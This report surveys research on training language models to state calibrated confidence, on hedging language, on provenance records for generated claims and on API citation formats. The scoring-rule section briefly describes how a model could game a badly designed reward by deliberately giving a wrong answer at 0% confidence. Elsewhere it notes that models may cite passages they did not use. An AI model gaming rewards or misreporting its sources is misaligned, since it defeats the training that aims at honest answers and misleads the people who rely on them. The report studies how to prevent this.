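A one-point penalty for wrong answers sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, and a nine-point penalty sets it at 90%. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to change their scoring. They argue that adding a few separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because developers would still optimize for the main benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. It adds that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

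This argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. A grader that checks only the answer gives the same score whether the model adds "55%" or "99%", so training on that score doesn't directly push the percentage up or down. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded answers more likely, and rewarded only correctness. The model then got 63% of its test questions right, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly those scores.

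### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

To improve the number, training has to reward it. Suppose that, given everything the model has to go on, its answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and it reports a confidence $q$. With probability $p$ the answer is right and the squared error is $(1-q)^2$. With probability $1-p$ it is wrong and the squared error is $q^2$. The expected loss is

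$$
\begin{aligned}
p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 &= q^2 - 2pq + p \\
&= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).
\end{aligned}
$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on the reported confidence $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$, so honest reporting has the lowest expected loss. If $p$ is 0.6, reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.24, reporting 90% gives 0.33 and reporting 100% gives 0.40.

Squaring the error is essential. With the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the expected loss would be

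$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q,$$

which keeps falling as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. A model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by reporting 100%, for an expected loss of 0.40 compared with 0.48 for an honest report.

The derivation shows that reporting confidence honestly is the best policy given the information the model uses, but it doesn't supply that information. This matters for training because a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones does best by reporting its average accuracy for every answer.

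### Training methods built on the Brier score

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score directly to the model's token probabilities. After an answer, the model writes "Confidence:" and a whole number from 0 to 100. Just before it writes the number, it assigns a probability $r_i$ to each possible number $i$. The training loss is the Brier score averaged over those probabilities:

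$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} r_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives "95" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1. The loss is 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.2², or about 0.82, and moving probability from "95" to "20" lowers it. The method needs only graded answers, with no estimate of what the right confidence would have been. Training took 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors.

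Damani and colleagues instead add the Brier score to the reward in reinforcement learning, a method they call RLCR. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$, and it receives

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

By the derivation above, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. Honest reporting ($q = p$) raises this to $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by trading accuracy for calibration. Without the reward's correctness term, the best expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, and a model could earn the maximum of zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

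Other proper scoring rules can fail even when the reward includes correctness. The logarithmic score fails because its penalties have no upper limit. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, reporting 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero.

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, ECE was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR. Accuracy on those datasets was higher with RLCR, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first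 had the model imitate written examples of uncertainty analysis. That version was the best calibrated, but it lost significant accuracy on new kinds of questions.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward multiplied out, so their results are another test of the same idea. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%.

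They also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable, so that software could look up evidence before the model settled on an answer. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore earns more points on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from the model finishing its responses properly, because the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required form also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%.

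*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons through a problem, because it has different information at each point. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so the training target is the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. After reasoning, the target is 1 if the answer it reached on that attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong.

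On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model to 0.028, compared with 0.211 after training for correctness alone and 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence score. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 0.022, but the best competing method was nearly as good at 0.023, and two others had slightly higher AUROC. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with correctness-only training for the smaller model and 1.6 points lower for the larger one. Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics problems to choose which version of each model to report, which probably makes all the methods look a little better than they are.

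Reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only modestly. On new datasets, its confidence rose by 5.0 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when the answer was wrong. The choice of target mattered more. When the researchers swapped the two targets, ECE rose on all three new datasets at both model sizes. For the larger model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

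The table compares the three methods on questions like those used in training and on new datasets. The first number in each pair comes from the untrained model for Li and colleagues, and from a model trained only for correctness for the other two. The figures for new datasets are averages over four, six and three datasets respectively, and some were calculated from the published results.

| Study | Model | ECE, same kind of questions | ECE, new datasets |
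|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Li and colleagues | Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.16 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30 billion parameters | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.18 |

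Training reduced calibration error on new datasets in every row, but the remaining error was usually several times the error on familiar questions. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B under ConfTuner, which stayed badly calibrated even on familiar questions. Training may not reach the minimum of a loss, even when honest reporting is proven to minimize it.

It is less clear whether training connects the stated number to the internal signal that Miao and Ungar found. Guo and colleagues think it does, because confidence training left most of the model's internal representations unchanged and sharpened a pattern that already existed. Two other results suggest that much of the gain doesn't require access to the model's own activations, since an outside judge can learn which questions tend to be hard. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings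 had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a separate copy of the base model to judge the answers of their correctness-only model, and it reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on new datasets, close to RLCR. On new datasets, though, RLCR separated right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did (AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.58), so a model that rates its own answers may still have some advantage.

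### Learning an average instead of the difficulty of each question

Training can lower both ECE and the Brier score just by teaching a model to state its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as Model B does in the earlier example. Stating the true chance that each answer is correct would lower the Brier score further, but that is much harder to learn.

Finlay and colleagues tested one comparison method that elicited confidence only before reasoning, and it seems to have matched confidence to accuracy only on average. With this method, their larger model reached an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance.

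Wang and colleagues observed a milder case when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The finished model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They trace the problem to the confidence scores that models give before this training starts. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so it can't reward a low number that the model never writes. If the model writes confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training pressure on that value is

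$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing it and $J$ is the average reward over all values. A value that the model writes once in a thousand responses gets a thousandth of the pressure that its advantage would otherwise produce. The model then shifts among the few high numbers it already uses until their average fits. ConfTuner's loss has the same form, so the formula applies there too.

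Their remedy is a preparatory stage called CalibSFT. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the attempts succeed, correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. It learns the confidence score from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

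With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713. Both measures also improved for all four other reinforcement learning methods tested, with no loss of average accuracy. The preparatory stage isn't enough by itself, because on subjects other than mathematics it improved ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but worsened AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

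In Wang and colleagues' own benchmark results, RLCR without preparation still raised the model's AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics and from 0.657 to 0.694 on other subjects, so the model had learned something about individual questions, though less than it could have. *RL-ARC* (2026) proposes a different way to give the model more to learn from, which is to also use the confidence it states about its reasoning.

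### Do hedging words reflect the model's confidence?

Most chatbot answers express confidence with phrases such as "probably" or "I think" rather than percentages. A model might use these phrases differently from people but still consistently. If the model always said "perhaps" with answers that it repeats 90% of the time when asked the same question again, a developer could translate "perhaps" as 90% confidence.

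Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models and 11 datasets. They told each model to hedge when uncertain. They measured its internal confidence in a sentence by how rarely other responses to the same question contradicted that sentence. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it.

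The same phrase reflected different levels of confidence in different datasets. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence in one dataset differed from the measured confidence of new sentences with that phrase by 0.11 in the same dataset and by 0.26 in others. Different phrases also had similar averages, especially in larger models, although those models' averages varied less across datasets than smaller models' did.

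Most models did rank the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

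The results above concern agreement among the model's own responses. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested whether models hedge more when their answers are more likely to be wrong. They collected human ratings of how confident thousands of sentences sound and used them to train a small model that gives any sentence a numerical confidence score. The table shows AUROC for two leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

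| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, with no instruction about confidence | 0.504 | 0.616 |
| Wording, when told to hedge if uncertain | 0.528 | 0.818 |
| Stated percentage | 0.723 | 0.492 |

GPT-5's wording was almost useless as a guide to its accuracy, even with the instruction to hedge, while its percentages were fairly informative. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. The instruction also lowered Claude's ECE from 0.542 to 0.196, which suggests that it had information about its accuracy that its default wording left out. In the survey of 80 models described earlier, wording was the best guide to accuracy, but those models were asked for their confidence, whereas readers who ask an ordinary question get the default wording.

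Even a model that receives a correct probability may describe it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions of events such as floods and cancer. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models mostly repeated their choices for identical inputs, but the order of their phrases often contradicted the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models exact values instead of raw samples did not solve this, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words.

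The results for certainty may be too harsh. The scoring penalizes a model for leaving phrases unused, but every simulated prediction was fairly precise, so a model that sensibly never chose "completely uncertain" would have lost points.

Fine-tuning can improve hedging. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* fine-tunes models on examples built from their own responses. The method samples ten responses to a question, estimates confidence in each from how often the others contradict it, and rewrites each response with a matching hedge. For example, confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely", and confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 becomes "very likely". The researchers then score how well the wording matches the model's consistency, as described earlier. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

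The 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2 scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges, and 0.78 after training. The improvement carried over to two other question sets, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Some of the trained model's answers are awkward to use. For example, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, it named someone and added that this person was unlikely to be the director. The answer reflects the model's low confidence, but a reader would probably prefer "I don't know".

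Tao, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B in a similar way, using example sentences written by larger models, and measured how well its hedges matched its accuracy. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, AUROC rose from 0.501 to 0.733 and ECE fell from 0.440 to 0.284. On SimpleQA, which had supplied the training questions, AUROC rose only from 0.479 to 0.577 and ECE fell only from 0.778 to 0.755. After training, the model's answers to these hard questions still sounded far more confident than its accuracy justified.

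## How can confidence and source records be attached to a single generated claim?

To attach a record to a claim, software has to split the answer into single claims, link each one to evidence, score it, log the steps that changed it, and keep the record with the claim when the text is passed on. Data formats that can hold most of this have existed for more than a decade. Making the judgments that go into the record is harder, especially judging whether the evidence supports the claim. The main commercial interfaces supply only part of a full record, and some now supply less than they did in 2025.

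### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a chatbot writes about George Harrison, "He was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and he recorded part of it in Bombay." Either half of this sentence could be wrong while the other is right, so each half needs its own confidence and source records. Once the answer is finished, a second model can split the sentence into separate claims, but it must also replace "he" and "it" with names so that each claim makes sense on its own.

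Splitting can change what a claim means. If a splitter shortens "Some critics consider the album his best" to "The album is his best," it creates a claim the chatbot never made. If it removes a hedge such as "probably," the record should store the hedge in a separate field so that a cautious statement doesn't turn into a firm one.

The right size for a claim isn't obvious. Harrison's age follows from two dates, so a splitter could treat each date and the age as separate claims. Software could then match each date to one passage, but there would be three records instead of one, and the record for the age would have to point to the other two.

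*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, compares two well-known methods for checking the statements in an answer. FActScore breaks the answer into very small "atomic" facts and checks the support for each. RAGAS also breaks the answer into statements, but it checks them against all the retrieved text at once, so its output doesn't show which passage supports which statement.

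### Linking and scoring each claim

A good source record points to a specific passage, so that the reader doesn't have to search a whole document for it. Software can easily log which passages were in the model's input when it wrote the claim, but being in the log doesn't mean that a passage supports the claim, or even that the model used it. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. In their scheme, a passage whose content may have flowed into a claim is only a "candidate" until a person or model has judged whether it supports the claim.

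The record needs separate scores for how well the source supports the claim and how likely the claim is to be true, each with a note on how the software obtained it. Kim and Kang found that the token probability of the same answer can vary widely with the prompt, so a score of 0.73 recorded without its method or prompt is almost impossible to interpret later.

### A worked example of a claim record

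Suppose a company builds a research assistant from several parts. A search tool retrieves Wikipedia's article on Harrison, and a writing model drafts the answer and gives its confidence. A splitting model extracts the claims, and a checking model compares each one with passages from the article. The table shows a record such a system could keep for the claim about Harrison's age, using invented scores.

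| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Claim 17, version 1 | Software |
| Claim | George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. | Splitting model |
| Original wording | He was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out | Software, copied from the answer |
| Source | Wikipedia's article on Harrison, with the exact revision and time of retrieval | Search tool |
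| Evidence | The passages giving his birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) | Writing model chooses them; software copies the text |
| Support | The two passages together imply the claim | Checking model |
| Support score | 0.97 | Checking model |
| Confidence that the claim is true | 0.93 | Writing model states 0.98; a calibration program lowers it |
| Confidence method | Stated percentage, corrected using 2,000 graded answers about musicians | Software |
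| History | Search, draft, split and check, each with a time and a model or program version | Software |
| Human review | None | Reviewer, if there is one |
| Status | Current | Software |

These entries differ in reliability. The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts provenance information by origin, and its categories fit the table well. "Instrumented" information, such as the log of which page the search tool retrieved, comes from the software that runs the agent. "Inferred" information, such as the support verdict, is a later judgment by a person or model. "Declared" information, such as the passages the writing model names as its evidence, is the agent's own report, and it is the least reliable because a model may cite a passage it didn't use.

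More detailed logging would not improve the weaker entries. According to the survey, even a log of every token wouldn't show whether a passage supports a claim. Judging support requires an agreed standard for what counts as support and someone to apply it. To find out whether the writing model depended on the passage, a developer has to remove the passage, rerun the step and see whether the claim changes. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step of a run and using the rest of the budget for reruns and for human or model judgments.

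A record can most easily become wrong during editing. For example, an editing model might change "came out" to "was recorded" to improve the wording. Harrison began recording the album in November 1967, when he was 24, so the new sentence is misleading at best, and the two cited dates are no longer enough to verify it. If the software keeps the old record, a support score of 0.97 is now attached to a claim that the checking model was never run on.

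The simplest way to avoid attaching old records to a reworded claim is to treat any change of wording as a new version. The new record links to the old one, and its support and confidence fields stay empty until the checks have run again. To detect changes, the software can store a hash of the claim, a short code computed from the text that almost certainly changes if even one letter does. Rechecking harmless edits, such as a corrected comma, takes extra computation, so a developer may want to use a model to classify which edits matter. The version history should then include those classifications.

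### The context that a score needs

Even the record above leaves open what anyone should do with the 0.93. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, propose a notation for the missing context. They write an uncertainty statement as

$$u = \langle s, o, d, r, (a, c)\rangle.$$

Here $s$ is the signal, such as a score or a warning, $o$ is what the signal is about, $d$ is the decision it serves, and $r$ is where it is recorded. The last two entries are $a$, the actor whose uncertainty the signal expresses, and $c$, the actor who uses it.

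In their example, an employee asks a company policy assistant whether a contractor can get an exception to buy a laptop with the travel budget. The assistant finds rules for employees but little about contractors. The table shows how this uncertainty is passed on from the model to an auditor.

| Signal | What it is about | What it is for | Where it is recorded | Whose uncertainty | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
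| Internal confidence | The draft answer | Steering the next step | Inside the model | The model's | The model |
| Score for the draft | The draft answer | Deciding whether to answer, abstain or ask a person | The system's working data | The model's | The surrounding software |
| Warning that the policy seems incomplete | Whether there is enough information to decide | Informing a person | On the employee's screen | The system's | The employee |
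| Note that contractor questions often need a person | Whether the assistant is fit for such questions | Evidence for oversight | Audit records | The system's | An auditor |

The second row covers the quality of the draft, while the third covers the missing information. If the software had shown the employee only a draft score of 0.6, they might have concluded that the answer was probably right and gone ahead. The warning is more useful because it identifies what is missing and recommends a human review.

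Xia and colleagues also note that a score can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Sorting claims for review requires only that doubtful claims tend to get lower scores, while an automatic cutoff requires scores that keep the same meaning over time. In the Harrison record, the 0.93 score estimates whether the claim is true, and the calibration correction makes it partly the system's estimate rather than the model's. The record would be clearer with two more fields for the score's intended decision and intended user. The framework provides a vocabulary for describing scores, but Xia and colleagues did not test whether systems that record these details make better decisions.

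### Existing formats for claims and their history

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, covers the history part of a record. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing such as an article or a claim, an activity happens over time, and an agent is a person, organization or program that bears responsibility. In PROV terms, the drafting step is an activity that used the Wikipedia article and generated the Harrison claim, and the writing model is the agent associated with that step. PROV can also be used to record that the claim was derived from the article.

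PROV has no standard way to state that a source supports a claim. When Wang and colleagues matched their nine types of relation to PROV, "support" and "contradict" were the only two with no counterpart. PROV records how something was produced, whereas support depends on comparing what two texts say. A developer can add a support relation, but other programs will understand it only if they share the definition.

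RDF, another W3C standard, stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "*Wonderwall Music*, release date, November 1968". A plain triple has no room for a source or a confidence score. One method of adding them, called reification, gives the statement its own identifier and describes its three parts in separate triples. Further triples can then add the source or score. Reification is wordy, since one annotated fact takes at least five triples. Another method puts the triple in a group, called a named graph, and attaches the annotations to the group. An extension called RDF-star lets one triple refer directly to another.

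With reification or RDF-star, a database can store information about a statement without asserting that it is true. This suits generated claims, because a system can record "a model claimed this with 30% confidence" without storing the claim itself as a fact.

A nanopublication uses named graphs to record a single scientific claim. One graph contains the assertion, another records where it came from, and a third gives details of the nanopublication itself, such as who created it and when. Separating the last two is useful because the person who publishes a claim is often not the one who discovered it. Many nanopublications also have an identifier that contains a hash of their contents, so a changed claim no longer matches its identifier. Confidence scores are optional, and the format doesn't define how to calculate them.

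Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia and its sister projects, attaches references to individual statements. Editors can also add qualifiers, such as the date to which a population figure applies, and give each statement a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. They use the deprecated rank to keep a known error, with its source, so that nobody adds it again in good faith. A rank helps a program choose among several statements, but it isn't the probability that a statement is true. "Preferred" often marks the most recent figure, and a "normal" statement may be quite certain.

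Google's Knowledge Vault, which its researchers described in 2014, gave each of its claims a calibrated probability of being true. Programs extracted the claims from web pages as triples (subject, relation, object). The system combined their results with estimates of each triple's plausibility based on existing databases, and the researchers calibrated the probabilities using Freebase, a database of facts. Scoring these claims was easier in one respect than scoring a chatbot's, because they were already simple triples from a fixed list of relations. A sentence such as "Harrison's Indian recordings shaped his later work" doesn't fit that format, and there is no database of right answers to calibrate its probability.

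C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a file, such as a photo or video. The record lists which camera or program made the file and what edits followed. A reader can use the signature to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the content is true. An image generator can correctly sign a picture of an event that never happened, and a news outlet can sign an article that gives the wrong age for Harrison. A valid C2PA record would show where the false claim came from, which helps a reader who already knows whether to trust the signer.

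### Grading everyone who passed the claim on

All these formats can store who handled a claim, but none rates how reliable the handlers are. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, borrows a method for this from Islamic scholarship on hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Scholars kept each report with its *isnad*, the full chain of people who had passed it on, and developed a discipline called *rijal* to judge each person's honesty and accuracy. Raja treats the sources, programs, models and human contributors behind a claim as its narrators.

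Each narrator gets a grade of reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected for each subject, because a model that is accurate about history may be poor at quantum mechanics. A new model version starts without a grade. The chain gets the grade of its weakest member, and a chain with an unrecorded step can't rank above weak. Independent chains that carry the same claim can raise its grade. Since a reliable chain can still pass on a mistake, the system also checks the claim's content against the information it already has. It uses both results to decide whether to serve the claim, hold it for review or quarantine it.

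Raja's worked example is the claim that a photon's momentum is $p = h/\lambda$, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The chain runs from an OpenStax physics textbook through a PDF reader to two steps by a language model. The textbook and the PDF reader have good grades, but the new version of the model has no grade, so the chain does not reach the top tier. The content check then finds an existing page that gives momentum as $p = mv$, mass times velocity. The system withholds the new claim and sends the conflict to a person, who sees that the two formulas apply in different areas of physics and adds this to both pages.

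Grading a claim by the weakest member of its chain is simple, but it ignores the chain's length. If four steps each have a 5% chance of corrupting a claim, and the errors are independent, the claim has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of remaining intact through all four, compared with 95% for any single step. Raja's published database design includes a numeric score calculated as the minimum over the chain, and anyone who reads that score as a probability will be overconfident about long chains. Raja recommends showing users the grades instead of the decimals, partly to avoid false precision.

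To test the system, Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and had a program corrupt some of them, for example by flipping signs or swapping digits. Two PDF readers and two models had preset error rates between 1% and 18%. The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected narrator, 29% of those in the test. This confirms that the system followed its rule, but the rejected model corrupted only about 15% of the claims it handled, so most of the quarantined claims were probably intact.

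The grading partly failed. Audits correctly identified the model with the 15% error rate, but the older PDF reader, which had the highest error rate, never received a grade because it had handled too few claims in any one subject. Grading by subject makes a missing grade more likely because it divides the evidence about each narrator into smaller portions.

The system also served very few claims, never more than 4.8% in a comparison with a system that served claims by confidence score, because its content checker could not verify most ordinary textbook prose. None of the claims it served were corrupted, while about 15% to 16% of those served by the other system were. The two rates aren't comparable, as Raja acknowledges, because the other system served between 20% and 90% of the claims and its confidence scores were placeholders unrelated to the errors. The test also assumed a human reviewer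 who never makes mistakes, which may largely explain why the system served no corrupted claims. The proposal is a clear design for recording who handled a claim, but there is no evidence so far that it beats simpler methods.

### Gaps in existing systems and tests

Raja's difficulties fit a wider pattern. Wang and colleagues found three gaps in the research on evidence tracing:

- Few systems combine detailed records with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions. Systems that check claims mostly look at retrieved text and final answers, and leave out tools, memory and messages between agents.
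- None of the benchmarks in their catalog, which has 25 entries, tests the complete chain from source to final answer or action.
- Descriptions of existing systems rarely report any protection against someone changing the record afterward. An auditor then has to trust whoever holds the log.

Wang and colleagues found these works by following citations from 15 starting papers and rated them without a second, independent rater, so they may have missed or misjudged some systems. The second gap is still likely to persist, because the right answers for such a benchmark are hard to define. Two careful annotators can draw different histories of the same run. For example, if a passage was available and agreed with the claim, but the model would have written the same thing without it, only one of them may list it as a source. Scoring a system against a single reference history would partly measure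 how closely its output matches the annotator's habits. The survey suggests reporting accuracy for each link separately, or accepting any history that fits the log.

Missing steps are another problem, because readers can't detect them from the log alone. Wang and colleagues suggest testing completeness by comparing the ordinary log with one from a reference program that records everything.

### What model interfaces and agent protocols provide

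Developers usually use a commercial model through a programming interface (API), and the API's output limits the records they can build. The table summarizes the three largest providers' documentation as of autumn 2026. It also draws on developers' reports and Hsiao's finding about Claude's token probabilities.

| | Google (Gemini) | OpenAI (GPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from answer to source | Start and end of the supported text, with a list of sources | Position of the citation in the answer | Separate blocks of text, each with its own citations |
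| Source passage | For some retrieved documents | File search results on request | Exact quote and its location |
| Support score | Empty since Gemini 2.5 | None in the citation | None in the citation |
| Token probabilities | On some older models | In GPT-6 models, only with reasoning off | Never offered |

No provider's citation format has a field for the probability that the claim is true. Developers who want that probability have to ask the model to state it, or calculate it themselves.

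Anthropic's format comes closest to a claim record. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software first divides plain text and PDF documents into sentences. Claude's answer then comes in blocks, and a block that contains a claim can include a list of citations. For a plain text document, each citation includes the quoted passage and its first and last character positions. The model only identifies the passage, and software then copies the quote from the document, which should prevent invented quotations. The quoted passage may still not support the claim, a problem the next section discusses.

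Claude's citations to PDFs give page numbers instead of character positions, and Claude can't cite images. If a developer asks for an answer purely in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, the response may have few citations or none. This matters for claim records because the programs most likely to use them are also most likely to need JSON. Anthropic advises asking for one line per field, building the structured record afterward, and checking that every value has a citation, because the API doesn't guarantee one.

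Google's format marks the part of the answer that a source supports by its start and end, counted in bytes. A plain English letter takes one byte, but an accented letter usually takes two, so a program that counts characters instead will mark the wrong place in a French answer, and the error grows with each accented letter. The positions also stop matching when another program edits the text. The format also includes a copy of the supported text, which a developer can use to find the claim again.

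In OpenAI's format, the documented positions for a web page citation mark where the citation appears in the answer. For a file, the format gives only the point where the citation should be inserted. Software has to work out where the cited claim begins, and it may well get this wrong when a sentence contains two claims.

Google's citation format used to include a support score. In an example from Google's documentation, one stretch of text had two sources, with scores of 0.954 and 0.977. According to the Google Cloud reference, only Gemini 2.0 and earlier models still return these scores, but two developers reported different behavior. Stanka (2025), in *When google grounded search confidence search are missing?*, reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped returning scores overnight in June 2025, although the model name and the request were unchanged. Another developer, who quoted the documentation's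 example in *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store?*, had the same problem with 2.0 Flash but still got scores from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A separate Google Cloud page for its Python library, *google.cloud.aiplatform v1.types.GroundingSupport*, still describes the field as a list with one score per source. A program written from that page could fail on an empty list or, worse, read a missing score as zero. Gemini's format also has a dynamic retrieval score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether a web search would help with the question and is easy to mistake for confidence.

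Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted them as a way to build more reliable applications. They were withdrawn from Gemini 3.1 Pro, as mentioned earlier, and a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that a preview of Gemini 3 Pro was also affected. J_Kvt found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.6 Flash didn't return them either, though the older 2.5 Flash still did.

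OpenAI's response format still has a field for token probabilities, but *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the request for them unless reasoning is turned off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off, so they can't supply the probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, but only without the reasoning that many difficult tasks need. For the strongest models, the main remaining ways to score a claim are stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers.

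Agent protocols, the shared rules by which AI systems exchange data, leave developers to decide how to attach confidence and source records to a claim. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents send each other tasks and results. In their 2025 versions, neither had a standard field for a claim's confidence or lineage. MCP did have an optional "priority" between 0 and 1, but this describes how important a piece of content is. Both protocols let developers add custom fields, so an agent could send the whole Harrison record along with its answer. The receiving agent would still need a definition of "confidence: 0.93", which neither protocol provided. The number could refer to the truth of the claim, the support from the source or the success of the task.

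## Do the cited sources support the claims they are attached to?

Cited sources often don't support the claims they are attached to. In audits published in 2026 of leading AI products, the share of checked claims or citations that passed ranged from 39% to 89%. The products differ, but much of that range seems to come from how auditors chose their questions and defined support.

### Two measures of citation support

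Rashkin and colleagues' test, described earlier, applies to a single claim. They call a claim that passes "attributable to identified sources". To grade a whole answer, auditors count passes in two ways:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

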